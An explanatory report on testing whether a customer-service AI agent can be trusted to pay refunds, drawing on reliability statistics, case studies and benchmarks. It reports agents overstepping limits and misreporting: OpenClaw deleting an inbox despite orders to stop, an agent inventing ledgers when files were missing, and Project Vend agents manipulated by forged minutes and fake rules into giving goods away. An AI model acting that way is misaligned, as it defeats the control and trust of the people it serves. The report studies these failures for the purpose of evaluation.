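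Even the way an agent calls its tools can change its score. In an early version of the test, agents had to call every tool through one general command. One model scored near zero because it called the tools by their own names instead, and the problem disappeared when Srivastava made those names work.

Srivastava did not test any leading proprietary model and says it is an open question whether one would pass everything or lose reliability in the same way. None of the three models tested made a forbidden payment, but the software was simulated. Srivastava warns that a strong score would not justify letting an agent move money unsupervised.

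### Tasks with many steps

Sorting a ticket takes roughly one decision. A refund might take ten steps, including reading the claim, finding the order, checking the deadline, confirming the return and calculating the amount. If each step fails 0.6% of the time and any failed step spoils the refund, the agent gets 5.8% of refunds wrong (1 − 0.994^10). A 50-step task would go wrong 26% of the time.

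The manager should therefore count finished refunds rather than the steps within them. Five hundred clean steps make up only 50 clean ten-step refunds, so the two bounds agree at 5.8%. The calculation can overstate the risk, because an agent may notice an earlier misreading when it looks up the order. It can also understate the risk if an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

### Rare errors with very large losses

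The expected-loss table uses the same cost for every failure. Suppose that once in 10,000 claims the agent follows a forged instruction and sends $200,000 to a fraudster. This error alone costs an average of $20 per claim. There is a 95% chance that it won't occur in a trial of 500 claims. The manager would then calculate a maximum loss of 30 cents per claim, based on ordinary $50 refunds. The error has a 63% chance of happening at least once in the first month of 10,000 claims.

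The average also doesn't distinguish many small losses from one large one. A retailer can budget for small errors that cost $20 per claim, but a single loss of $200,000 might close a small shop. If the manager uses the worst possible loss in the calculation instead, the result is 0.6% of $200,000, or $1,200 per claim, which is far too high for 500 clean runs to justify unsupervised refunds.

### Passing by luck

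The bound applies to one trial of a length chosen in advance. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the bound has a 5% chance of passing one trial, but a 40% chance of passing at least once if the manager lets it try ten times. The problem is worse with short trials. An agent that gets 2% of cases wrong has a 36% chance of completing 50 clean runs, and a 90% chance of doing so at least once in five separate sets of 50.

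One remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned attempts. With five attempts at 1% each, the agent needs about 770 clean runs in one attempt to support the same 0.6% bound, up from 500. This works if each attempt uses new cases, but not if the manager rewrites the agent's instructions after each failure and retests it on the same 500 claims, because the instructions gradually come to fit those claims.

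*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a program that classifies types of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, an AI model proposed up to eight changes to the program, and a promotion rule decided whether to adopt one. The rule used the same test examples every time. Sun and colleagues then checked each promoted change on 50,000 examples that no rule had used. With 2,000 test examples, a rule that adopted the best-scoring change made 75 false promotions over 30 repetitions, nearly 20% of its total. For the worst rule, the share was 20.7%. Increasing the test set to 10,000 examples reduced the 75 false promotions only to 71.

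Their own method, REUSE, tells the proposing model whether a change was promoted but not how it scored. It also requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. In round t, after p promotions and with K candidates per round, each comparison may use this share of the total error allowance α:

δ = α × w × v / (C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1))

Here w is 1/(t(t + 1)), v is 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)), and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to spread the p promotions over the earlier rounds. With α at 5%, one candidate per round and no promotions so far, the allowance is 1.25% in the first round and 0.023% in the tenth.

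REUSE made no false promotions and, with 2,000 examples, improved the program's accuracy by 7.02 percentage points, about as much as the best-scoring rule did. Dividing the allowance equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons also prevented false promotions but improved accuracy by only 2.35 points. The experiment covers a single classification task. The guarantee is only that each promoted version is better than the one it replaced, and the retailer needs to know more than that before letting an agent pay refunds.

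### What reliability engineers found

Engineers ran into the same arithmetic when they began putting software in aircraft and power stations. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. They ask what a failure-free test of length t₀ proves to someone with no prior opinion of the software. Under their model of such an observer, the chance of a further time t without failure is:

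t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. So 500 clean refunds give even odds that the next 500, about a day and a half of work for the retailer, will also be clean. The chance of a clean month of 10,000 claims is under 5%. An aircraft manufacturer that wanted even odds of a billion failure-free hours would have to test for a billion hours.

Fixing errors along the way improves software, but with diminishing returns, because the frequent faults appear early and the rare ones remain. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident in a fix except to run the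 software for a long time afterwards. A manager should therefore restart the count of clean runs after a change to the agent's model, instructions or tools.

They also saw no way, in 1993, to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because a program's reliability depends on where it runs. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

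*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least that safe, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, and longer if a car caused a death. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. The retailer could reach the same precision in about five months, because an agent that gets one refund in 500 wrong would make 96 errors in about 48,000 claims.

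The trade group NetChoice, in *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn't Human*, puts Waymo's total at 220.6 million miles with passengers and no driver. Even this full public record is less than the mileage that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths.

Simulation would let the retailer run 500,000 refunds in days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. They add that the doubt then shifts to whether the test itself can be trusted, including the part that judges each answer. For the retailer's test to be realistic, its simulated customers would have to lie about as often and as convincingly as real ones. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove, because the limit depends on the system and the available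 evidence.

### What earlier evidence can save

The zero-failure bound leaves out what the manager already knows. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that claims about software safety are rarely certain, so expert judgement will remain part of them. The difficulty is using that judgement without making the result depend on optimism.

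Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, propose a version of conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor gives a probability to every possible failure rate before the test and updates these probabilities with the results. Few people could justify such a complete list. Zhao and colleagues ask mainly for one judgement, the assessor's confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a target ε. They then work out the least favourable set of probabilities that fits this judgement. After n runs without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p, where p is above ε, is at least:

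θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In this worst case, a good system only just meets the target ε, and a bad one is only just worse than p. The table applies the formula to the retailer, which wants 95% confidence that the agent gets no more than one refund in 500 wrong. The target ε is one in 50,000, a hundred times stricter. The figures for cars come from Zhao and colleagues, who also set a target a hundred times stricter than the claim.

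| Belief before the test | Clean refunds needed | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 90% confident that the system meets the target | About 380 | 69 million |
| Zero-failure bound, no prior belief | About 1,500 | 275 million |
| 10% confident that the system meets the target | About 2,600 | 476 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the trial to about a quarter of its length, while a weak prior makes it longer. But clean running, however long, can't support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe one.

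The retailer would also have to justify its 90% confidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. The retailer's equivalent might be payment software that refuses any refund until the warehouse has scanned the returned item. The ticket record would not be enough, because even 3,000 clean tickets give a bound of 0.1%, which is 50 times the target, and that bound applies only to tickets.

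A supplier's history is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, an observer with no prior opinion who sees n successes in n projects should give the next a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. If all eight of a supplier's agents succeeded, the observer could therefore be 90% confident in the ninth. But success here means that each of the eight met the one-in-50,000 target, and hardly any supplier could show that. The ninth project must also resemble the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software projects.

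Later research extends the method to systems that change. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) covers the same vehicle in a new environment, which is close to the manager's question about whether the error rate transfers. The assessor has to state what is known about how the old and new failure rates are related, and can use only as much of the old record as that statement justifies. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related approach in which a company deploys vehicles in stages and uses each period of safe operation to support a prediction about the next. For the retailer, a useful statement would be one such as "the agent's error rate on refunds is no more than twice its rate on tickets", but nothing in the ticket data supports that.

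### Limiting the loss instead

If the retailer can't collect enough evidence, it can reduce the cost of a failure. The required number of clean runs is proportional to that cost, so an enforced limit that lowers the largest possible loss from $5,000 to $50 cuts that number by a factor of 100. With a $50 limit, 500 clean refunds are enough to hold the expected loss to 30 cents per claim. The limit also prevents the $200,000 payment, which no trial of reasonable length was likely to reveal.

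Bishop (2016) made a similar reply to the RAND calculation in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* He pointed out that seat belts and air bags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and will still do so in driverless cars. A company could therefore compare a driverless car with a human driver by counting crashes instead of deaths, which would take about a million miles. Evidence on crashes has in fact come sooner, as in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

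Littlewood and Strigini similarly suggested in 1993 that the system around the software be designed so that nobody has to rely on the software being nearly perfect. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so in practice engineers had to add separate safety mechanisms.

The payment system, rather than the agent, should enforce a payment limit, because the limit has to work even when the agent fails. The retailer also needs evidence that the limit works, but a fixed rule in ordinary software is much easier to check than an agent's judgement. The total paid out needs a limit too, because the retailer could still lose $3,000 a month on 10,000 refunds of $50 at an error rate of 0.6%. Payment limits don't protect customers whose valid claims the agent refuses, so the manager would have to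 test refusals separately.

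## Listing what changes when the agent handles money or serves outside customers

A limit on payments reduces the cost of an error, but the manager still has to estimate how often the agent will make one. The agent's record on tickets is not a reliable guide, because refunds differ from tickets in at least seven ways that can raise the error rate or the cost of each error, even if the agent makes its choices the same way on both tasks. The manager can measure each of these factors on tickets and then on refunds.

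| What changes | On tickets | On refunds | What to measure in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of input | A few lines per request | Order history, emails and photos, sometimes covering months | Amount of text per case, and whether the agent still follows its standing rules in the longest cases |
| Precision of the instructions | A list of teams and topics | A policy with exceptions for "reasonable" cases | Error rate with the real instructions and with a fully specified version |
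| People who gain by misleading the agent | Almost nobody | Customers who want money | Error rates on honest and dishonest requests, kept separate |
| Permissions | Assigning a ticket | Paying money, changing orders, writing to customers | The most harmful action that the agent's account allows |
| Delayed outcomes | The wrong team notices when it opens the ticket | The finance department may notice weeks later | Days from an error to its discovery, and the share of planted errors that anyone finds |
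| Irreversible actions | Forwarding the ticket fixes it | The retailer may never recover the money | Share of errors that staff can undo, and how many actions the agent takes after an order to stop |
| Responsibility to outsiders | The retailer's own staff | Customers who can bring a legal claim | Share of the agent's statements that contradict published policy |

### A test inbox and a real inbox

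In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let an open-source agent called OpenClaw work on her real email inbox. The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so.

The agent started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot, which shows the agent running a command, labelled a "nuclear option", to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, told it to stop, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent later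 told her that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without her approval.

All of this evidence comes from Yue's own posts. TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened to the inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the event as reported rather than confirmed. The screenshots are detailed, though, and Yue called it a "rookie mistake", which would be an embarrassing story for someone in her job to make up.

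The cause is less certain. Yue believes that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent's software replaces the older conversation with a summary, and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. According to OpenClaw's documentation, compaction happens automatically by default when a session nears the limit of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that she had given the instruction only in the chat, not in the memory file that survives compaction.

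This is plausible, but a lost instruction would not explain why the agent ignored orders that Yue had just sent, because compaction in OpenClaw keeps recent messages intact. PC Gamer reports that OpenClaw is supposed to abort when it receives the single word "stop", which Yue never sent on its own. The agent told her afterwards that it remembered the instruction, but this proves little because she had just repeated it in her question. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue suspected another cause. She had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one.

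### Checking that instructions survive a long session

Even if compaction did not cause Yue's problem, other research suggests it could cause the same problem for the retailer. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran seven models through 1,323 episodes in which they had to follow a rule. The models never broke the rule while they could see it. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes on average and 59% at worst. All of the violations came from episodes where the summary had dropped the rule, and the models broke it in 38% of those. A rule like "Ask a clerk before paying more than $100" is an organisation's own policy, and the increase for such policies was 8.3 times as large as for basic safety norms.

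An agent can lose a rule like this and still finish its work, so the usual measures of success may not reveal the loss. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), models with the largest context windows scored almost the same on standard tests with and without forced compaction. But in real sessions between people and coding agents, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which tests this kind of instruction on 750 cases per condition, gives an example much like Yue's, in which the summary drops the user's constraint and turns the job into deleting promotional and spam emails. The paper proposes extracting such constraints and storing them separately from the summary.

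The retailer can check for this on tickets. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lets testers choose how full the context window must be before compaction starts. The default is 90%, but it could be set low enough for a few dozen short tickets to trigger compaction. The manager would give the agent a rule at the start, such as asking before it closes any ticket, and then check whether it still asks after each compaction. If the agent forgets the rule 30% of the time, ten tests have a 97% chance of revealing it. To rule out a violation rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the manager would need 59 tests without a violation.

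Without these tests, three months of clean tickets may contain no evidence about long sessions. If the test inbox never triggered compaction, Yue's weeks of good results included no runs under the condition she thinks caused the failure, so the upper bound on the failure rate under that condition was still 100%.

### Which criteria would have caught the inbox failure

Yue changed only the inbox and wanted her agent to keep suggesting deletions for her to approve. Because she had not decided to promote it, a promotion criterion would have helped only if a change in working conditions also triggered a review. The approval step was a sentence in a chat, so when the agent stopped following that sentence, it went from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

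A correction rate measured on the test inbox would not have revealed the problem, because the agent had done well there. The AWS trust score would have had the same weakness. The score's safety minimum might have demoted the agent once the deletions began, but some emails would already have been in the trash.

Several other schemes had a better chance:

- Feng and colleagues' proposed certificate lapses when an agent's environment changes, so the new inbox would have required a fresh assessment.
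- *The Digital Apprentice* demotes an agent when its inputs look too unfamiliar. This would have worked if the system counted a much larger inbox as unfamiliar, and not just emails on new subjects.
- *A-CPES* asks for evidence from rare operating conditions, but someone would have had to think of a full context window as one of them.
- Malik's safety layer, which blocks any action with too large an effect, probably had the best chance of these, because it does not depend on anyone predicting the cause.

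The simplest protection would have been to give the agent an account that could read emails but not move or delete them. The agent's job was to make suggestions, so that access would have been enough, and limiting it this way required no criterion for autonomy.

### Instructions that leave more to the agent

The refund agent will probably work from vaguer instructions than the ticket agent. A ticket about a missing payslip goes to payroll, while a company might have a policy of accepting late returns "where reasonable" and rely on its clerks to know what that means.

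Milsom's master's thesis, *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), measured how much the wording of instructions matters in financial office work. Milsom wrote 12 tasks, such as adding up a client's assets or arranging a meeting, and gave an agent a brief and a specific version of each. In one task, the agent had to compare beneficiaries' shares of a trust across two sets of records. The brief version named the files and the columns to produce. The specific version added five steps, told the agent to use the copies already on its computer, and required it to upload the result. Milsom calls the brief version "high autonomy", but nobody approved the agent's actions in either version, so the agent's autonomy did not change in the sense used here.

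| | Brief instructions | Specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints passed | 24 of 49 (49%) | 34 of 49 (69%) |
| Tasks fully completed | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Average number of steps | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Average cost per task | $0.137 | $0.124 |

All ten extra checkpoints came from four of the 12 tasks, and the other eight tasks did not change. If the wording made no difference, the four tasks that changed would all have improved by chance one time in 16, so 12 tasks are too few to tell whether the wording helped. The specific version also directed the agent to local files, so some of the improvement came from avoiding the online systems where it often failed to log in. On the three tasks that involved communicating with colleagues, the agent passed 5 of 14 checkpoints with either version. The model was GPT-4o, and a newer model may need less guidance.

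When the agent could not open a file, in some runs it made up ledgers or balances and carried on, mostly when its instructions were brief. This is the most worrying result for a retailer, because a refund agent that invented return records while the warehouse system was down could pay many false claims before anyone noticed. The manager can test for this by switching off a data source during a trial of each task and counting how often the agent stops and reports the problem.

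To measure the effect of wording, the manager could have the agent process 200 past refund claims twice, once with the real policy and once with a version that spells out every exception, then do the same with 200 tickets. If the agent gets 6% of refunds wrong with the real policy and 1% with the detailed one, the policy needs rewriting before anyone gives the agent more autonomy. If both figures are 6%, something other than the wording is causing the errors. The two versions may produce the same result on tickets, and then the ticket record wouldn't show how much the wording matters for refunds.

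### Project Vend and customers who push for a better deal

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, ran the best-known trial of an agent that deals with customers and money. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on the office chat system, while people did the physical work.

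It lost money instead. The steepest loss came from metal cubes, which became popular after an employee asked for one as a joke. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs and sold many cubes for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into offering discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. An employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

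The second phase changed many things at once, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes:

- **Models:** Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5.
- **Tools:** Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering.
- **Procedures:** Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product.
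- **Other agents:** A supervising agent called Seymour Cash set targets and approved financial decisions, and another agent took over custom merchandise.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reads Anthropic's chart as showing that the shop lost heavily in April and May 2025 and made steady weekly profits from October. Anthropic counts the required procedures among the most useful changes, but it did not test the changes separately. Its employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which alone would have improved the figures, so the new design probably explains only part of the improvement.

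After the supervising agent was added, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole price of the item. A criterion that counted only discounts would have made the change look like a great success. The retailer has the same problem if it counts wrong refunds and ignores vouchers, so it should measure the total value the agent gives away.

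Seymour Cash was also a weak supervisor. It refused over 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that both agents used the same model and shared many blind spots. A manager who appoints one agent to check another should therefore test the checker with planted errors, as they would test a clerk.

Customers caused only some of the failures in the two phases. The table separates the failures that involved pressure or deception from those that did not.

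| Failure | Did someone push or mislead the agent? |
|---|---|
| Discount codes, lowered prices and free items | Yes, by asking and arguing |
| Metal cubes sold below cost | Not necessarily; the agent quoted prices without checking its costs |
| Telling customers to pay into an account that did not exist | No |
| Agreeing to a contract on future onion prices, which US law bans | An employee proposed it, but the agents did not recognise that it was illegal |
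| Offering someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage | No, the agent was responding to a report of theft |
| Announcing that an employee had been elected chief executive | Yes, by claiming votes without evidence |

Better tools and procedures can fix below-cost pricing, but they did much less to stop people from deceiving the agent in a trial at the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic installed the shop in the newspaper's office in November 2025, around the time its own shops were making steady profits. According to the newspaper's report, republished by To Vima, the older version of Claudius kept to its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. After the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists, one of them cited a fake company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought and gave away a PlayStation 5, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

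The newsroom then received the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. It turned down requests for lower prices until a journalist produced forged minutes showing that the board had suspended Seymour's authority. Both agents accepted the forgery, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that a full context window might have contributed. The journalists knew they were there to break the system, and the model had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic sells. Most of the retailer's customers won't try as hard to break it. Still, much the same design made money with one group of customers and gave everything away to another, so a good record with the first group was poor evidence of how it would do with the second.

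For refunds, the manager should measure honest and dishonest claims separately. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 0.5% of honest claims and 20% of dishonest ones. If 1% of claims are dishonest, it wrongly pays about 0.7% of all claims. If word spreads that the agent is easy to fool and dishonest claims rise to 10%, that rate rises to about 2.5%, even though the agent has not changed. Staff cannot get the 20% figure from the ticket record, but they could find it by submitting false claims with invented stories and edited receipts, and by continuing to argue after a refusal. One journalist needed more than 140 messages to change Claudius's behaviour, so a test that ends after the first refusal would miss such failures.

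### Permissions and the time it takes to stop

The manager should judge an agent's permissions by what its account allows, because a record shows only the actions the agent has taken. The manager can log in with the agent's credentials on a copy of the system and try the most harmful actions available, such as paying the same refund twice or sending money to a new bank account. The same test on the ticket system might show that the agent can already read payroll details it has never needed. The manager should also check that work labelled low-stakes really is, because some operators ran AI evaluations in 2026 that they thought were isolated but that reached real organisations. Newton's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026) describes one such case, involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

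When actions are hard to undo, the time it takes to stop the agent also matters. In Yue's case, at least three minutes passed between her first question and her last order to stop. Her emails were in a trash folder, and people can usually restore trashed emails for a while. If a refund agent were clearing a backlog at ten $50 payments a minute, the same three minutes would cost up to $1,500.

The manager can rehearse stopping the agent while it works on tickets. At a random moment during a busy period, someone orders the agent to stop and counts how many more actions it takes. That person should use whatever words come naturally, since few people will remember an exact command in an emergency. They should also test a switch that cuts off the agent's access without its cooperation. The manager can then repeat the test on a copy of the payment system, where cancelling a payment already in progress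 may take longer than stopping work on a ticket.

### Responsibility to customers

An agent with no access to money can still cost its owner money through what it tells customers. The leading example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight after his grandmother died in November 2022, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But Air Canada did not give the discount after travel, as a page linked from the chatbot's answer explained. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the discount, and the airline refused.

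Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it had carelessly given him misleading information, and that he had reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason for a customer to check one part of the website against another. A retailer therefore cannot assume that a correct returns policy elsewhere on its site will protect it from liability for an agent's wrong answer.

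Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The total is about 25% more than the damages, not counting staff time spent on the dispute. The manager's estimate of the cost of a failure should include these extra costs.

The ruling is a limited guide to other cases. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Air Canada said its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so a better-prepared company might do better. The tribunal had no details about how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may have been much simpler than a current AI agent. However, the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology.

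The case also shows how long an error can take to come to light. An Air Canada representative acknowledged the chatbot's "misleading words" 89 days after Moffatt's conversation with it, once he had sent a screenshot. The ruling came a year after that. If the refund agent gets one claim in 500 wrong and handles 30,000 claims in the three months before anyone notices, it will have made about 60 errors by then.

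A wrong answer may not appear in the refund record. If the agent tells a customer that late returns are fine, then correctly refuses their late claim a week later, the customer has a complaint much like Moffatt's. The manager should have someone compare a sample of the agent's messages with the published policy, whatever the refund decision was. Staff also ask the ticket agent about policy, such as how long they have to claim travel expenses, so the manager can measure the share of wrong answers there too. These errors are easy to miss unless someone reads the messages, because a colleague who gets a wrong answer will usually ask someone else.

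## Testing whether the agent itself acts differently when the stakes rise

An agent may do worse on refunds than on tickets because the environment is harder to work in, but it may also choose differently because more depends on its choices. Stakes sensitivity is a change in an agent's choices when the only difference is how large the consequences are or whether they are real. If the retailer's agent is sensitive to stakes, a trial on $50 refunds may poorly predict how it will decide $5,000 refunds, even when the claims are otherwise alike.

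### Running the test and judging the result

To test whether the stakes affect the agent's decisions, the manager copies a past claim, changes only the amount, and has the agent decide each version many times. For example, a customer returns a watch two days late and gives a plausible reason. The agent sees this claim at $50 and at $5,000, with the same policy, order history and explanation. It might pay the $50 version 90% of the time and the $5,000 version only 60% of the time, handing the rest to a clerk.

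The extra caution is probably appropriate, because the clerk's check costs $4 in both cases but protects 100 times as much money on the larger claim. Refusing the larger claim 40% of the time would be harder to defend, since the lateness and the excuse are the same. If the retailer's policy requires a clerk's approval above $500, however, the agent should hand over every $5,000 claim, and 40% is far too low.

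The manager should also change a detail that ought to make no difference, such as the customer's first name or the order of two sentences in the policy. If that changes the payment rate by 25 points, a 30-point difference in the rate between the two amounts is weak evidence that the agent is responding to the amount.

A trial on $50 claims is less informative if the agent is more cautious with expensive claims, even when that caution is appropriate. The manager would expect the agent to pass one claim in ten to clerks, but it would pass them four in ten of the $5,000 claims. The trial would also reveal little about errors among the $5,000 claims that the agent does pay, because it selects those more strictly. An agent that ignores the stakes is easier to predict, though the retailer might not want it handling large sums.

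In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) tested whether models act differently when the stakes change but the applicable rule does not. They took rules on honesty, confidentiality and respect for people's choices from professional codes in medicine, law, finance and national security, and wrote low-stakes and high-stakes versions of scenarios governed by the same rule. For example, a doctor's duty to be open with a patient applies even when the information seems minor. Twelve models answered each scenario ten times, and a panel of three AI models judged whether the answers followed the rule.

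The answers did so 93.7% of the time when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low, so on average a low-stakes trial would have made these models look worse than they were. But 43 of the 144 combinations of model, profession and value showed a gap of more than 20 points, and in five of those the rate was lower at high stakes. Llama 3.1 70B followed the medical honesty rule in every high-stakes answer but in only 8.8% of low-stakes ones. On medical confidentiality, Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% at low stakes to 30% at high stakes.

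Both failures fit a single tendency to disclose more when the consequences sound serious. This helps when a rule requires openness but hurts when it requires secrecy, so the manager would have to test each of the retailer's rules separately. The scenarios were hypothetical, and no doctor, lawyer or other professional checked them. The overall gap seems solid, since it stayed between 9 and 11 points whichever of the three judges Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used. Asking a model to advise instead of decide changed its score by less than a point.

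### The Rethink Priorities benchmark

The most detailed measurements come from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, tested how willing nine models were to gamble: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

In their basic gamble, a model has a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens and otherwise wins nothing, so the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. The model can take a fixed number of tokens instead. The researchers vary this number from 5 to 15 and offer each amount 50 times. The certainty equivalent is the fixed amount at which the model takes the sure option half the time. A model that gambles when offered 5, 6 or 7 tokens and takes the sure option from 8 upwards has a certainty equivalent of about 7.5. It is risk-averse,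 because it gives up about 2.5 tokens on average to avoid the gamble. A risk-neutral model cares only about the average, so its certainty equivalent is about 10, or near 9.5 in practice if it takes the sure tokens when the two options are worth the same.

To measure the effect of scale, Mikaelson and colleagues switched to dollars and raised the gamble's average value from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble still offered even chances of winning 50% more or 50% less than the average, so the model could win $5 or $15 in the smallest gamble and $5 million or $15 million in the largest. The table shows what share of the average value each model would give up to avoid the gamble.

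| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million | Sure amount worth as much as the $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | $7.6 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% | $8.5 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% | $8.5 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% | $9.2 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero | $9.6 million to $10.4 million |

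The instructions stated the gamble's average value, so a failure to calculate it does not explain why the models became more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure of the cause. The models may be copying people, who also tend to avoid risk more as the sums grow, or their training may have taught them to be careful when a decision has large consequences.

Whether this caution is appropriate depends on whose money it is. Someone investing their own money could sensibly take a sure $7.6 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, because the last few million would change their life less than the first few. An investment fund that faces many such choices would give up an average of $2.4 million each time it took the sure amount. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that an owner might test a model with $1,000 of investments before giving it a whole retirement fund, and find that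 it invests the larger sum differently.

For the retailer, the effect is likely to be smaller. Going from $50 to $5,000 is only two of the test's six tenfold increases. If Sonnet 5's caution rises evenly, those two would account for about 5 of its 14 points. But every gamble in the test had even odds and left the model with a gain. A refund agent more often faces a small chance of a large loss, which the benchmark does not cover.

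### Consequences that only sound real

A trial may also mislead because the agent has no reason to think that anything depends on its answer. Mikaelson and colleagues tested a version of this by repeating the token gamble with an explanation of what the tokens would bring. Each token would be worth $10 to a person, while for an AI system tokens would bring more computing power or make its future answers more helpful and better aligned. Nobody received any of these things, so the experiment compares a bare hypothetical with a more detailed one. It doesn't show what a model would do if real money depended on its choice.

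The added consequences still made a difference. The paper reports that eight of the nine models responded to them, but its results describe reliable responses from only seven. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond, and Qwen3-8B gave no usable estimates when the consequence affected an AI system. Twenty comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and in 18 of them the model became more cautious.

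Who would receive the tokens also mattered, though not for four of the nine models. With no consequence attached, Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person, and Opus 5's was 9.10 and 7.98. The largest combined change in conditions, from choosing for itself with no consequence to choosing for a person with money attached, lowered Kimi's certainty equivalent by 1.42 tokens, Opus 5's by 1.20 and Gemini's by 1.06.

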